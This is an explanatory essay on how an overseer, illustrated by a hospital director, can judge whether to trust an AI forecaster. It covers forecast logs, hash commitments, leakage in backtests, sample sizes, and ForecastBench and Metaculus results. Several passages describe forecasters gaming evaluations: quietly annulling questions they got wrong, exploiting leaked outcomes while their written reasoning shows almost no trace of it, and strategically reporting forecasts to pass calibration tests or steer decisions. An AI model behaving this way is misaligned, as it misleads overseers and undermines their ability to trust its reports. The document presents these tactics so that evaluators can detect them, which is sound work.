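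Choosing which questions to forecast can have a similar effect. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes a tool that scans the busiest markets on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. The tool screens out markets where the company doesn't expect to add value, such as sports and cryptocurrency. This is sensible for making money, but a record built this way covers only questions on which the forecaster expected to do well, and the hospital director's question may not be one of them.

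### What to log

The director can prevent most of this by deciding what will count before the AI makes its first forecast. She or an outside party should take these steps:

1. Write the questions, or draw them at random from a longer list, so that the forecaster can't avoid the hard ones.
2. Register a single forecaster, which means a named model version with a fixed prompt, fixed tools and a fixed number of runs to average.
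3. Require a probability for every question by the same deadline, and score a refusal as 50%.
4. Choose the scoring rule and the date on which she will apply it.
5. Store each forecast, with the time it arrived, somewhere that the forecaster can't edit.

The log should keep every entry. If the AI revises a forecast, the log should record the new probability separately and keep the old one. It should also keep questions that turn out to have no valid answer, with the reason for annulling them, because a forecaster that could quietly remove such questions would be tempted to declare a question invalid when its forecast was wrong.

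Fixing the version matters because a record is direct evidence only about the version that produced it. If the AI's developer releases a new model halfway through the hospital project, the old model's 300 forecasts are only indirect evidence about the new one, even if the new one is probably better. The director can run both models on the same questions for a few months and log their forecasts separately.

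She also needs to fix the number of runs in advance, since the same model can give different answers each time. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had language models trade shares in simulations of real markets. When two runs of the same model differed only in their random seed, the number that starts off the random choices, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models on the 2026 data were only 8.7 points apart. Someone who ran each model several times and reported only the best run could easily have reversed the ranking.

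### Proving the date of a secret forecast

Usually the AI can send its forecasts to the director or an auditor. But some forecasts should stay secret until people know the outcome. If customers learned that the hospital's AI gave its software supplier a 30% chance of insolvency, they might leave, and the supplier might become insolvent as a result. A cryptographic commitment lets the AI's operator prove later that the forecast existed by a certain date, without showing it to anyone now.

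The method relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters in the usual notation. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string or to find two files with the same string. Wang's benchmark uses these strings to identify the exact data files behind each result. For a forecast, the procedure has four steps:

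1. The operator writes a file containing the question, the probability, the model version and a long random number.
2. The operator runs the file through SHA-256 and sends the string to the director, who records when it arrived.
3. After the outcome, the operator gives her the file.
4. She runs the file through SHA-256 herself. If she gets the same string, the operator had this exact forecast when the string arrived.

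The random number keeps the forecast secret. Without it, someone could write out the file for every whole percentage from 0 to 100, hash all 101 versions and see which one matched.

A matching string proves that the operator committed to this forecast, but not that it was the only one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. An operator could repeat the tipster's fraud by committing to all of them, waiting for the outcomes, and opening only the file with all ten answers correct. Every string would still match, and every date would be genuine.

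The director can prevent this by accepting only one numbered commitment per question and scoring any that the operator fails to open as 1, the worst Brier score. The operator could still make different commitments to other hospitals and later advertise the ones whose forecasts came true, so she should give little credit to an old commitment unless a third party can show how many the operator made.

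### Why tests on past events mislead

A log can take years to fill up, so developers often use backtests, in which the AI forecasts events that have already happened as if it were working at an earlier date. A backtest gives a score within hours, but the score is valid only if the AI has no information from after that date.

When a model is tested on past events, the answers may already be in its training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always naming the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. A backtest on 2022 could therefore overstate how well such a model picks stocks.

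Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and the rest resolved after all the models' training data ended. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two sets. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason at length than for the others. An overseer checking for cheating would have found almost no sign of it in these models' written reasoning, 98.8% of which did not refer to anything after the pretended date.

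Search engines are another source of leaks. A common precaution is to restrict the AI's searches to pages from before the date of the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. Some pages had new text under an old date. One article from 2016 contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which was the answer to the question.

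El Lahib and colleagues measured how much such pages help, using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page containing the answer. With only clean pages, a model had a Brier score of 0.242, little better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.108. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, but an overseer who saw only the 0.108 would have mistaken a nearly useless forecaster for a good one.

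Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in time for a 2025 backtest only if she had already died. A forecaster that knows it is taking a backtest can therefore infer that the answer is no, without knowing anything about her health.

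A leak doesn't have to reveal the whole answer to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull on the forecast toward the outcome. Suppose an AI would honestly have given 40% to an event that happened, for a penalty of 0.36. If a faint memory moves it halfway to certainty, it says 70% and its penalty falls to 0.09. In general, if leaked information moves the forecast a share *w* of the way to the outcome, the penalty becomes

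$$(1-w)^2 \times \text{honest penalty}$$

so half the leaked signal removes three quarters of the penalty. The benefit is greatest on questions with surprising outcomes, which are also the ones where a correct forecast looks most like foresight.

Researchers often look for leaks by checking whether a model does worse on events after its training data ends, but a drop doesn't prove a leak. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because training data is more informative about the months just after it ends than about later ones. *Profit Mirage* found that all five AI trading agents it tested did markedly worse after their training data ended, but that drop may reflect both the loss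 of memorised answers and increasingly out-of-date training data.

Li and colleagues recognised that the same objection applies to part of their evidence, and they compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, did worse, scoring 0.204, although it was slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen. This is stronger evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 remembered the outcomes, but that model would also have had more legitimate background on late 2024.

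Zhang and Stadie think backtests can still be useful with a suitable comparison, such as a second model that could not have known the answers but whose knowledge becomes outdated in the same way. Using their methods, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five real models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Correcting for the number of strategies tried does not replace checking for leakage. Gencay deliberately gave one trading strategy access to future prices, and it passed every statistical test for selection.

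The director learns most from a backtest when the AI does badly. Leaked information usually improves the AI's score, so an AI that does badly even with that possible help is probably not worth a live trial. If it does well, she has a reason to start a log of its forecasts.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the director wants to know whether the AI forecasts better than her planning team. Both answer the same questions, and for each one she subtracts the AI's squared error from the team's. The average of these differences, *d*, is the AI's advantage in Brier score. If the differences have a standard deviation of *s* and the *n* questions are independent, *d* has a standard error of *s*/√*n*.

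By the usual 5% standard, she will call the advantage real if the measured average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true advantage has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.8*s*/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2} = \frac{7.84\,s^2}{d^2}$$

If the AI's true advantage is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10, she needs about 784 questions. If the advantage is 0.02 instead, she needs only 196. If the advantage is 0.01 but the standard deviation is 0.20, she needs 3,136. Even with the required number of questions, the test will miss a real advantage one time in five.

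Large disagreements take far fewer questions to settle. If the AI and the team were as far apart on every project as the AI's 80% and the director's 30%, and the AI was right, its average advantage would be 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.40. About 20 projects would then be enough. The director needs hundreds of questions only when the two forecasters are nearly equal, and then it also matters less which one she follows.

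She must not check the score every week and stop when the AI is ahead, because each check is another chance for the AI to be ahead by luck. Testing more systems has much the same effect. Even if she checked each system only once, and tested 40 AIs that were no better than her team, on average one would appear significantly better.

When a developer picks the best of many versions, luck alone can account for the whole margin. By the formula Gencay uses to adjust for selection, the best of 100 equally good versions will typically score about 2.5 standard errors above their average, if chance affects each one independently. With 784 questions and a standard deviation of 0.10, that is a difference of 0.009, nearly as large as the 0.01 the director was looking for. A developer may still use those questions to choose a version, but that version then has to perform well on new ones.

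### Questions that share a cause

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and many are not. If the director asks whether each of 28 wards will finish its training on time, and one supplier provides all the training, that supplier's collapse would make all 28 wards late. An AI whose forecasts happened to be pessimistic about the supplier would then be right 28 times for a single reason.

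If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. Suppose the director has 784 questions, 28 about each of 28 suppliers. With a correlation of just 0.2 within each group, they are worth about 122 independent questions, and she would need roughly 5,000 to get the precision she planned for. If the correlation were perfect, they would be worth 28. A simple safeguard is to average the differences within each group and treat the group as a single observation.

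Sometimes one event affects nearly every question. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster asked in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025, when many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain has a fair chance of appearing very accurate on all of those questions, while one that allows for both results will appear mediocre. If many AIs favor different outcomes, one that favored the correct outcome will probably rank first, even if none of them was trying to game the test.

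Paleka and colleagues recommend testing an AI over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different starting dates, so that they don't all depend on the unknown result of the same election. Adding more questions about 2025 would not remove this dependence. An AI's first year of results may therefore be much weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of questions.

### The trading profits claimed in 2026

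Trading can produce an unusually good record, because an exchange logs each bet before the outcome and the forecaster loses money if the bet is wrong. In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten two claims from the founders of AI forecasting companies. One founder said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said a company's AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's overall direction. Alexander believed both claims but said the second result could be luck.

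The first result multiplies the stake by about 57,000. At fair odds, no betting system gives $35 more than a 1-in-57,000 chance of growing to $2 million, so luck would be a very poor explanation if someone had chosen this account in advance. But nobody did. Alexander met its owner at a prediction-market conference, which people who had lost their $35 had less reason to attend. If 57,000 people had each bet $35 in the boldest possible way, we would expect about one of them to end up with $2 million.

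The list of trades would help distinguish skill from luck. Sixteen consecutive all-or-nothing wins at even odds would be enough to reach $2 million, but would be weak evidence of foresight if many people had tried it. Thousands of modest wins on unrelated events would be very hard to explain by luck. Alexander's account points to many modest wins, since he says AIs can bet on hundreds of markets every week. An overseer should ask for the exchange's own record of every account the company and its staff have controlled, including closed ones, with deposits and withdrawals.

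Even a real profit may not show the kind of foresight the hospital needs. The founder told Alexander that the AI could not repeat its performance because it had already taken the easy money on Kalshi. An AI can earn a lot by noticing mispriced bets before others do, but that is little evidence that it can predict how a two-year software project will turn out.

The claim about the stock market needs a further check, because a return can come from the kinds of shares held rather than from skill in picking them. A portfolio that is neutral to the whole market could still profit from holding, say, fast-growing companies in a year when they did well. Wang put six models through 91 simulated runs and found no statistically significant skill in any of them. In the median run, exposure to the market and to broad types of share accounted for 78% of the return. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) likewise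 attributes most of AI agents' returns to such exposures. These studies tested general-purpose models, but a company's specialised system may be better. The company could show this by publishing its daily returns, after costs, from a date fixed in advance.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to bet on Kalshi and reported the results of all six. After 57 days, every model had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, another betting exchange, the same models lost only 1.1% on average. A newer model gained 6.02% there in three days of simulated trading, the best return in the study. Publishing only that last figure would have been accurate but misleading. The models dated from early 2026 and had only basic tools, so the losses don't refute the founders' claims, but they do show that giving a capable model a betting account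 is not enough to make money.

Pictures of a winning account are not evidence of foresight. A 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, listed in Gwern's *'forecasting' directory*, reported that Polymarket had flooded social media with deceptive videos in which paid creators appeared to be getting rich.

### A published log of AI forecasts

A log kept by somebody other than the forecasting companies is more useful evidence. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, beside those of experts and of Metaculus's forecasters. The page keeps resolved and annulled yes-or-no questions visible, so readers can see the failures as well as the successes, and it includes each AI's reasons.

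These forecasts were made on different dates, so a later one may turn out to be more accurate simply because the forecaster had read more news. Mantic's forecasts are from 16 June, Preseen's from 8 and 21 July, and FutureSearch's from 7 to 27 July. The Metaculus figures are from 11 August, eight weeks after Mantic's. A fair comparison would match forecasts made on the same day, or compare each one with the Metaculus figure for that day.

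The page also labels each question with the date Metaculus recorded the result, which can be later than the event. Suppose an event happened on 10 July and Metaculus recorded it on the 20th. An AI that gave it a 99% chance on the 15th would seem to have predicted it, when the AI might only have read the news. Before scoring the log, a reader should look up when each event happened and exclude any forecast made afterwards.

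The experts answered questions about only six of the events. By the formula above, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the smallest advantage that six independent questions can reliably detect is about 0.11, which is far larger than the likely difference between good forecasters. Six events in one country's politics are also probably not independent, so the log will need many more rounds before it can show whether the AIs or the experts forecast better.

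## Scoring an AI against what others already knew

An AI's score means little by itself, even with a complete log of forecasts dated before their outcomes, because some questions are much easier than others. Suppose 5 of every 100 suppliers go bankrupt in a year. Giving every supplier a 5% chance of bankruptcy produces a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better), so an AI that scores 0.05 on these questions has done slightly worse than the base rate. Suppose another AI forecasts close elections, in which each side wins half the time. The base rate scores 0.25 there, so if this AI scores 0.20 over many elections, it has shown some skill, even though its score is four times as high as the first AI's.

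Skill in this sense is improvement over a baseline, a forecast that was available without the AI. A common measure is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{AI's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}$$

A forecaster that matches the baseline gets 0%, a perfect one gets 100%, and one that does worse than the baseline gets a negative number. The first AI has a skill of about −5% and the second 20%. On its five earlier project forecasts, the hospital's AI scored 0.134 and the base rate scored 0.24, which gives the AI a skill of 44%.

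Almost any AI looks skilful next to someone who answers 50% to everything, so the director should compare the AI with whatever she would otherwise use, such as the base rate or her planning team's estimate. For events that people bet on, she could use the market price, which is usually the hardest baseline to beat because anyone who knows better can make money by correcting it.

### A good score that adds nothing

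Suppose people bet on 100 events. The market gives 90% to fifty of them, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 happen, for a Brier score of 0.09. An AI gives 85% wherever the market gives 90%, and 15% wherever the market gives 10%. It scores 0.0925, and its developer could truthfully advertise that this is far better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every event 50%. But someone who already knew the market's prices would learn nothing from the AI.

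An AI can also score worse than the market and still be useful, if it makes different mistakes. Let *M* be the market's Brier score, *A* the AI's, and *D* the average squared difference between their forecasts. If an overseer gives the AI a weight of *w* and the market the rest, the blended forecast scores

$$(1-w)M + wA - w(1-w)D$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of the two scores, and the last is the gain from combining forecasts that disagree. Giving the AI a little weight improves on the price only if the AI's score is worse than the market's by less than *D*. In the example, the AI is worse by 0.0025 and *D* is 0.05², which is also 0.0025, so no weight helps. If the AI copies the price exactly, *D* is zero and adding its forecast can never help.

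*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a real AI that did worse than the market alone but improved on it when the two forecasts were combined. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, forecast 322 actively traded markets at five dates each. It scored 0.126, the market scored 0.111, and a blend with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106, better than either. By the formula above, the AI and the market must have differed by roughly 20 percentage points on a typical question, so the AI was not just repeating the price.

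Those were backtests, which always risk leaks. In a live test on 64 markets, the AI scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show which forecasts better. Still, an overseer who has a market price should check how much combining it with the AI's forecast improves the score, as well as which of the two scores better alone.

### How ForecastBench compares AIs with people

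The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with market prices and superforecasters. Karger, Chen and colleagues (*ForecastBench*, 2024) designed it to use only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so entrants can't have memorised them. It releases new questions every two weeks, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer.

Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates and regularly updated data, such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. One might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Entrants answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half are "market questions", which come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. Each comes with the platform's own forecast from ten days before the deadline. On a betting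 market this forecast is a price, and on other sites it is an average of people's forecasts. "Market price" refers to either kind below.

The human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters had nine days to work on 200 questions, starting with 20 each. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. Karger and colleagues took the median forecast on each question, based on an average of eight people per question. These medians had a Brier score of 0.096. The median forecasts from a survey of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best AI at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

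AIs that entered later answered different questions, so their raw scores are not comparable with the superforecasters'. ForecastBench deals with this by adjusting for difficulty. The formula, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets it out, is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{Brier score} - \text{question's difficulty} + \text{average difficulty}$$

For market questions on the main leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Apart from the constant at the end, the adjusted score is therefore the forecaster's error minus the market's, so it also measures skill over the price. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on these questions and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173.

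The leaderboard converts adjusted scores to an index on which 100 is perfect. Index scores from different dates are not comparable, because the average difficulty of the questions changes as more of them resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

### What "parity" meant in July 2026

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity between AI systems and superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked first among the AI systems, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute tested each against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A system as accurate as the superforecasters would end up at least as far behind them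 as Cassi did 41% of the time, and at least as far behind as Google DeepMind's entry 14% of the time.

A p-value of 0.41 means that the test found no clear difference, but one could still exist. The comparison gives market and dataset questions equal weight, so half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from those few dozen resolved market questions. A test with so little human data could easily miss a moderate gap in either direction.

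AIs had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute considers those questions well suited to language models because they involve looking up data and working out base rates. It gave more importance to the market questions, which often concern one-off events. Cassi's system now ranked above the superforecasters on those questions, but its lead was tiny. By August, Cassi had beaten the market price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters had beaten it by 0.0173, and the 95% interval around each figure was about 0.034 wide.

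The institute acknowledged that its extrapolation from 2024 data becomes less reliable with time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI victory. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied that AI systems that keep improving had matched human performance measured two years earlier. The difficulty adjustment can correct for differences between questions, but it can't show how well superforecasters would do today, and they may have improved too. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

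Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", even though discussing and updating forecasts is much of what makes them good. This is only partly right, because the 2024 round included a stage for discussion. But it lasted a few days, and the superforecasters could not revise their answers in the months that followed, which they would have done for a client.

Its third objection was that many of the questions don't need much judgment. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster adds that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. This problem of picking the best of many versions applies to any system that people single out because it leads the table.

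The most serious objection is that the AIs may be copying market prices, as the near-perfect correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen suggests. Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test in which an AI predicted the US central bank's interest-rate decisions only as well as the market did. According to its own explanations, the AI had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters, by contrast, gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market-implied chance was in the low 90s, and the cut happened.

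That example is weak evidence of insight, because a single success could also come from overconfidence. If the market stood at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.0064 better. Anyone who rounds 92% up to 100% will beat a well-calibrated market 92 times in 100 and lose badly the other eight.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers a little more evidence. The day before the election, superforecasters' forecasts for 16 races had a better Brier score than Polymarket's prices, 0.086 against 0.101. One race was still undecided when the forecasts were scored, but neither result would have reversed the order. Most of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the superforecasters were more confident in Democrats who won. They may have known more about each state, or they may have made a single correct judgment about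 the national mood.

### Did anyone beat the price?

Early AI entrants could have scored better on market questions by copying the market price. Alur and colleagues point out that the best AI in the 2024 round scored 0.109 on these questions, while the price given in its instructions scored 0.096 (lower is better).

In *The Copier Line*, a forum post from August, Dominus (2026) extended this comparison to every entry with at least 50 resolved market questions. There were 527 such entries, including the superforecasters' median. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

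Before the correction, 437 of the 527 were clearly worse than the price. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the price, about two of them should still, by chance, pass an ordinary test for beating it. Two passed convincingly, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench included from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, whose system the Forecasting Research Institute had named because it led the table, partly on the same questions.

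Dominus describes the yardstick as the market price that forecasters were shown, but the scores use the price from the day forecasts were due, ten days later, which complicates the headline result. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, where lower is better. An entrant who copied the older price would therefore tend to score worse than the market. On the leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries beat Dominus's estimate of what such an entrant would score, although this count involves no test of significance. The newer price is still a reasonable baseline, since entrants with web access could have looked up a similar price.

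The claim of parity is consistent with all of this. The institute asked whether the AIs were as good as the superforecasters, while Dominus asked whether either group was better than the market. Both groups could be equally good and a little better than the market. Dominus didn't find that either group clearly beat the market, so the result gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters to the AIs.

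Access to market prices affects how much it matters that an AI matches the superforecasters. Two forecasters who both copied the price would score the same, and neither would help someone who could already see it. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading AIs depend on market prices, because companies don't publish what they give their systems. ForecastBench's own simple models depend on prices almost entirely. Without them, the models scored 51.5 on the index, where answering 50% to everything scores 50. With them, the models scored 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying the prices. Bridgewater's more elaborate system was tested on 76 ForecastBench market questions, using a measure where lower is better. It scored 0.085 without seeing any prices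 and 0.075 with them, while the market scored 0.096. The backtest was small, but it suggests that a good AI can do well without copying prices.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus's contest series, now called FutureEval, avoids several of Good Judgment's objections. Each season Metaculus recruits people with excellent records on its site, whom it calls Pros, to answer some of the same new questions as AI bots. In the spring of 2026, according to Metaculus, ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

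Metaculus ranked the bots on questions the Pros did not answer, then combined the top ten into a team. Choosing the team on separate questions prevents bots from qualifying through lucky answers in the comparison itself. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score against the Pros is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}\right)$$

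If the bots said 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots score −9.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

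In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability than the Pros to what actually happened. By the spring of 2026, the difference was about 1%. The spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), was not published until September, so when Good Judgment replied to the parity claim in July, it could still cite Metaculus's Pros as leading "by a large margin".

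The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that the Pros were better. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, which we used for the interval in the table, so the contest could have missed a real advantage of 5% for either side. It also doesn't show that the bots improved after the spring, since that change has a p-value of 0.784.

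The near-tie is between teams, so it doesn't apply to an overseer who buys one AI system rather than a team of ten. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and Pros took nine of the top ten individual places. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more bots to a team doesn't always help, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

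An average can also hide how each team won. According to Metaculus, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions in the spring, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though the samples were small. FutureEval also has no market baseline, so it can compare bots with people but can't measure how much information either would add to a market price.

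Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest for human forecasters in which bots can compete but can't win prizes. According to de Neufville, a bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held first place and five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he warns against concluding too much from these results and compares them to exhibition matches.

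### What the scores cover

Nearly all this evidence concerns the near future. FutureEval's spring questions resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but it can't score those answers yet. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026, so when the institute announced parity on 16 July, none of that entry's forecasts was more than ten weeks old. A system could match superforecasters over ten weeks but do much better or worse than them over two years.

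Many of the questions also have nearly settled answers. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Forecasters gained most on the market where prices indicated the most uncertainty, so an average over all questions may understate an AI's value on uncertain ones.

Market and crowd forecasts can also be biased. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. An AI that learns from these forecasts may pick up the same bias.

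AI progress itself may be one of these subjects. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. For example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. A single miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. Forecasts of AI's own forecasting ability seem to have the same bias. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Five months later, the institute reported that AI had likely reached parity with the superforecasters.

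Matching human forecasters isn't the same as beating them, so those forecasts may still prove right, and some experts doubt that AI progress is unusually hard to forecast. But an AI that matches the best human forecasters may also share their errors. If an overseer asks such a system whether AI will be able to do some task by a given date, she should be suspicious of a low probability. Good scores on elections and interest rates don't show that the system is free of the bias toward underestimating AI progress.

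### Whether skill carries over

Alur and colleagues note that even superforecasters' ability does not necessarily transfer between domains. An AI's ability is more likely to transfer if whatever made it good at the old questions also helps with the new one.

The advantage of current systems seems to be mostly research. When Bridgewater's AI forecast 64 live markets without access to news search, its Brier score rose from 0.100 to 0.361, worse than answering 50% to everything. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is how quickly it can read documents and work out base rates. Preseen's system can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and for one Metaculus Cup question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

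This is encouraging for questions with a large public record, and less so for the hospital, because journalists don't report on whether the wards are finishing their training. The AI can compare the project with others that have been written about, but for recent news it depends on the files the director's staff choose to keep. Its research skills may carry over well if those files are thorough, but if the staff leave out bad news, the AI may do little better than the Bridgewater system did without a search engine.

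### Where the record supports deferring

The case for deferring is strongest on public questions that have plenty of published information and will resolve within a few months by a clear rule. On these, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as professional forecasters, at least when their forecasts are combined. The person deciding whether to defer is usually not a professional forecaster. In the 2024 round of ForecastBench, the public scored 0.121 and the superforecasters 0.096 (lower is better), so an AI that matches the superforecasters will probably beat an ordinary manager's guess. If the director needs to know whether the central bank will raise interest rates before she borrows, and has no market price to consult, she should normally use the AI's forecast instead of her own.

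If an active market exists, she should start with its price. The AI may still deserve some weight, as Bridgewater's system did, but only if it forecasts without copying the price.

The record gives much less support for deferring on events several years away, on private projects, or on the pace of AI progress. It is also little help in judging what would happen if the overseer chose differently, since the questions in these contests are mostly about what will happen, not what a decision would change. The AI's 80% forecast that no hospital will be using the new system by the end of next year is about a private project and won't resolve for more than a year, so the director can't use a public leaderboard to judge how far to trust it. She can get more relevant evidence by asking the AI and her planning team the same short-run questions about her own projects, such as whether the supplier will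 deliver by 30 June, and scoring both.

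## How a forecaster can pass the test and still mislead

The director can score the AI on dozens of short-run questions, but a good score should reassure her only if the AI was trying to forecast. A strategic forecaster chooses its reports to pass a test or steer a decision, regardless of what it believes. Economists and statisticians have studied which tests can detect such a forecaster since the 1990s, and many of their answers are discouraging.

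### Passing without knowing anything

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become well calibrated whatever the weather does, provided that it picks its forecasts partly at random. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly turned the paper away because the result "cannot be true". Hart also sets out a short proof. It measures calibration by the average gap between forecasts and frequencies,

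$$K = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\lvert r(d) - d\rvert$$

where *T* is the number of days, *n*(*d*) is the number of days with forecast *d*, and *r*(*d*) is the share of those days on which it rained.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who picks the weather to make the forecaster look bad. A forecaster who never randomises will lose, because the rainmaker can work out each forecast in advance, then send rain if the forecast is 50% or less and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points.

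A forecaster that randomises is harder to trap. Suppose first that it knew the rainmaker's method, which may itself involve chance, so it could work out each day's probability of rain and announce it to the nearest 10%. It would say 70% only when the true probability was between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck would add no more than about 5 points to this rounding error, so the gap between the forecast and how often it rained would be at most about 10 points.

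The forecaster doesn't actually know the method, but the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that it doesn't need to. In a two-player game with a finite number of strategies, if a player could do well against any strategy the opponent announced in advance, then one randomised strategy does as well against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, you can at least break even if you know how your opponent chooses, and you can also break even on average without knowing, by picking each move at random a third of the time. By the same reasoning, one randomised way of forecasting keeps the gap small whatever the weather.

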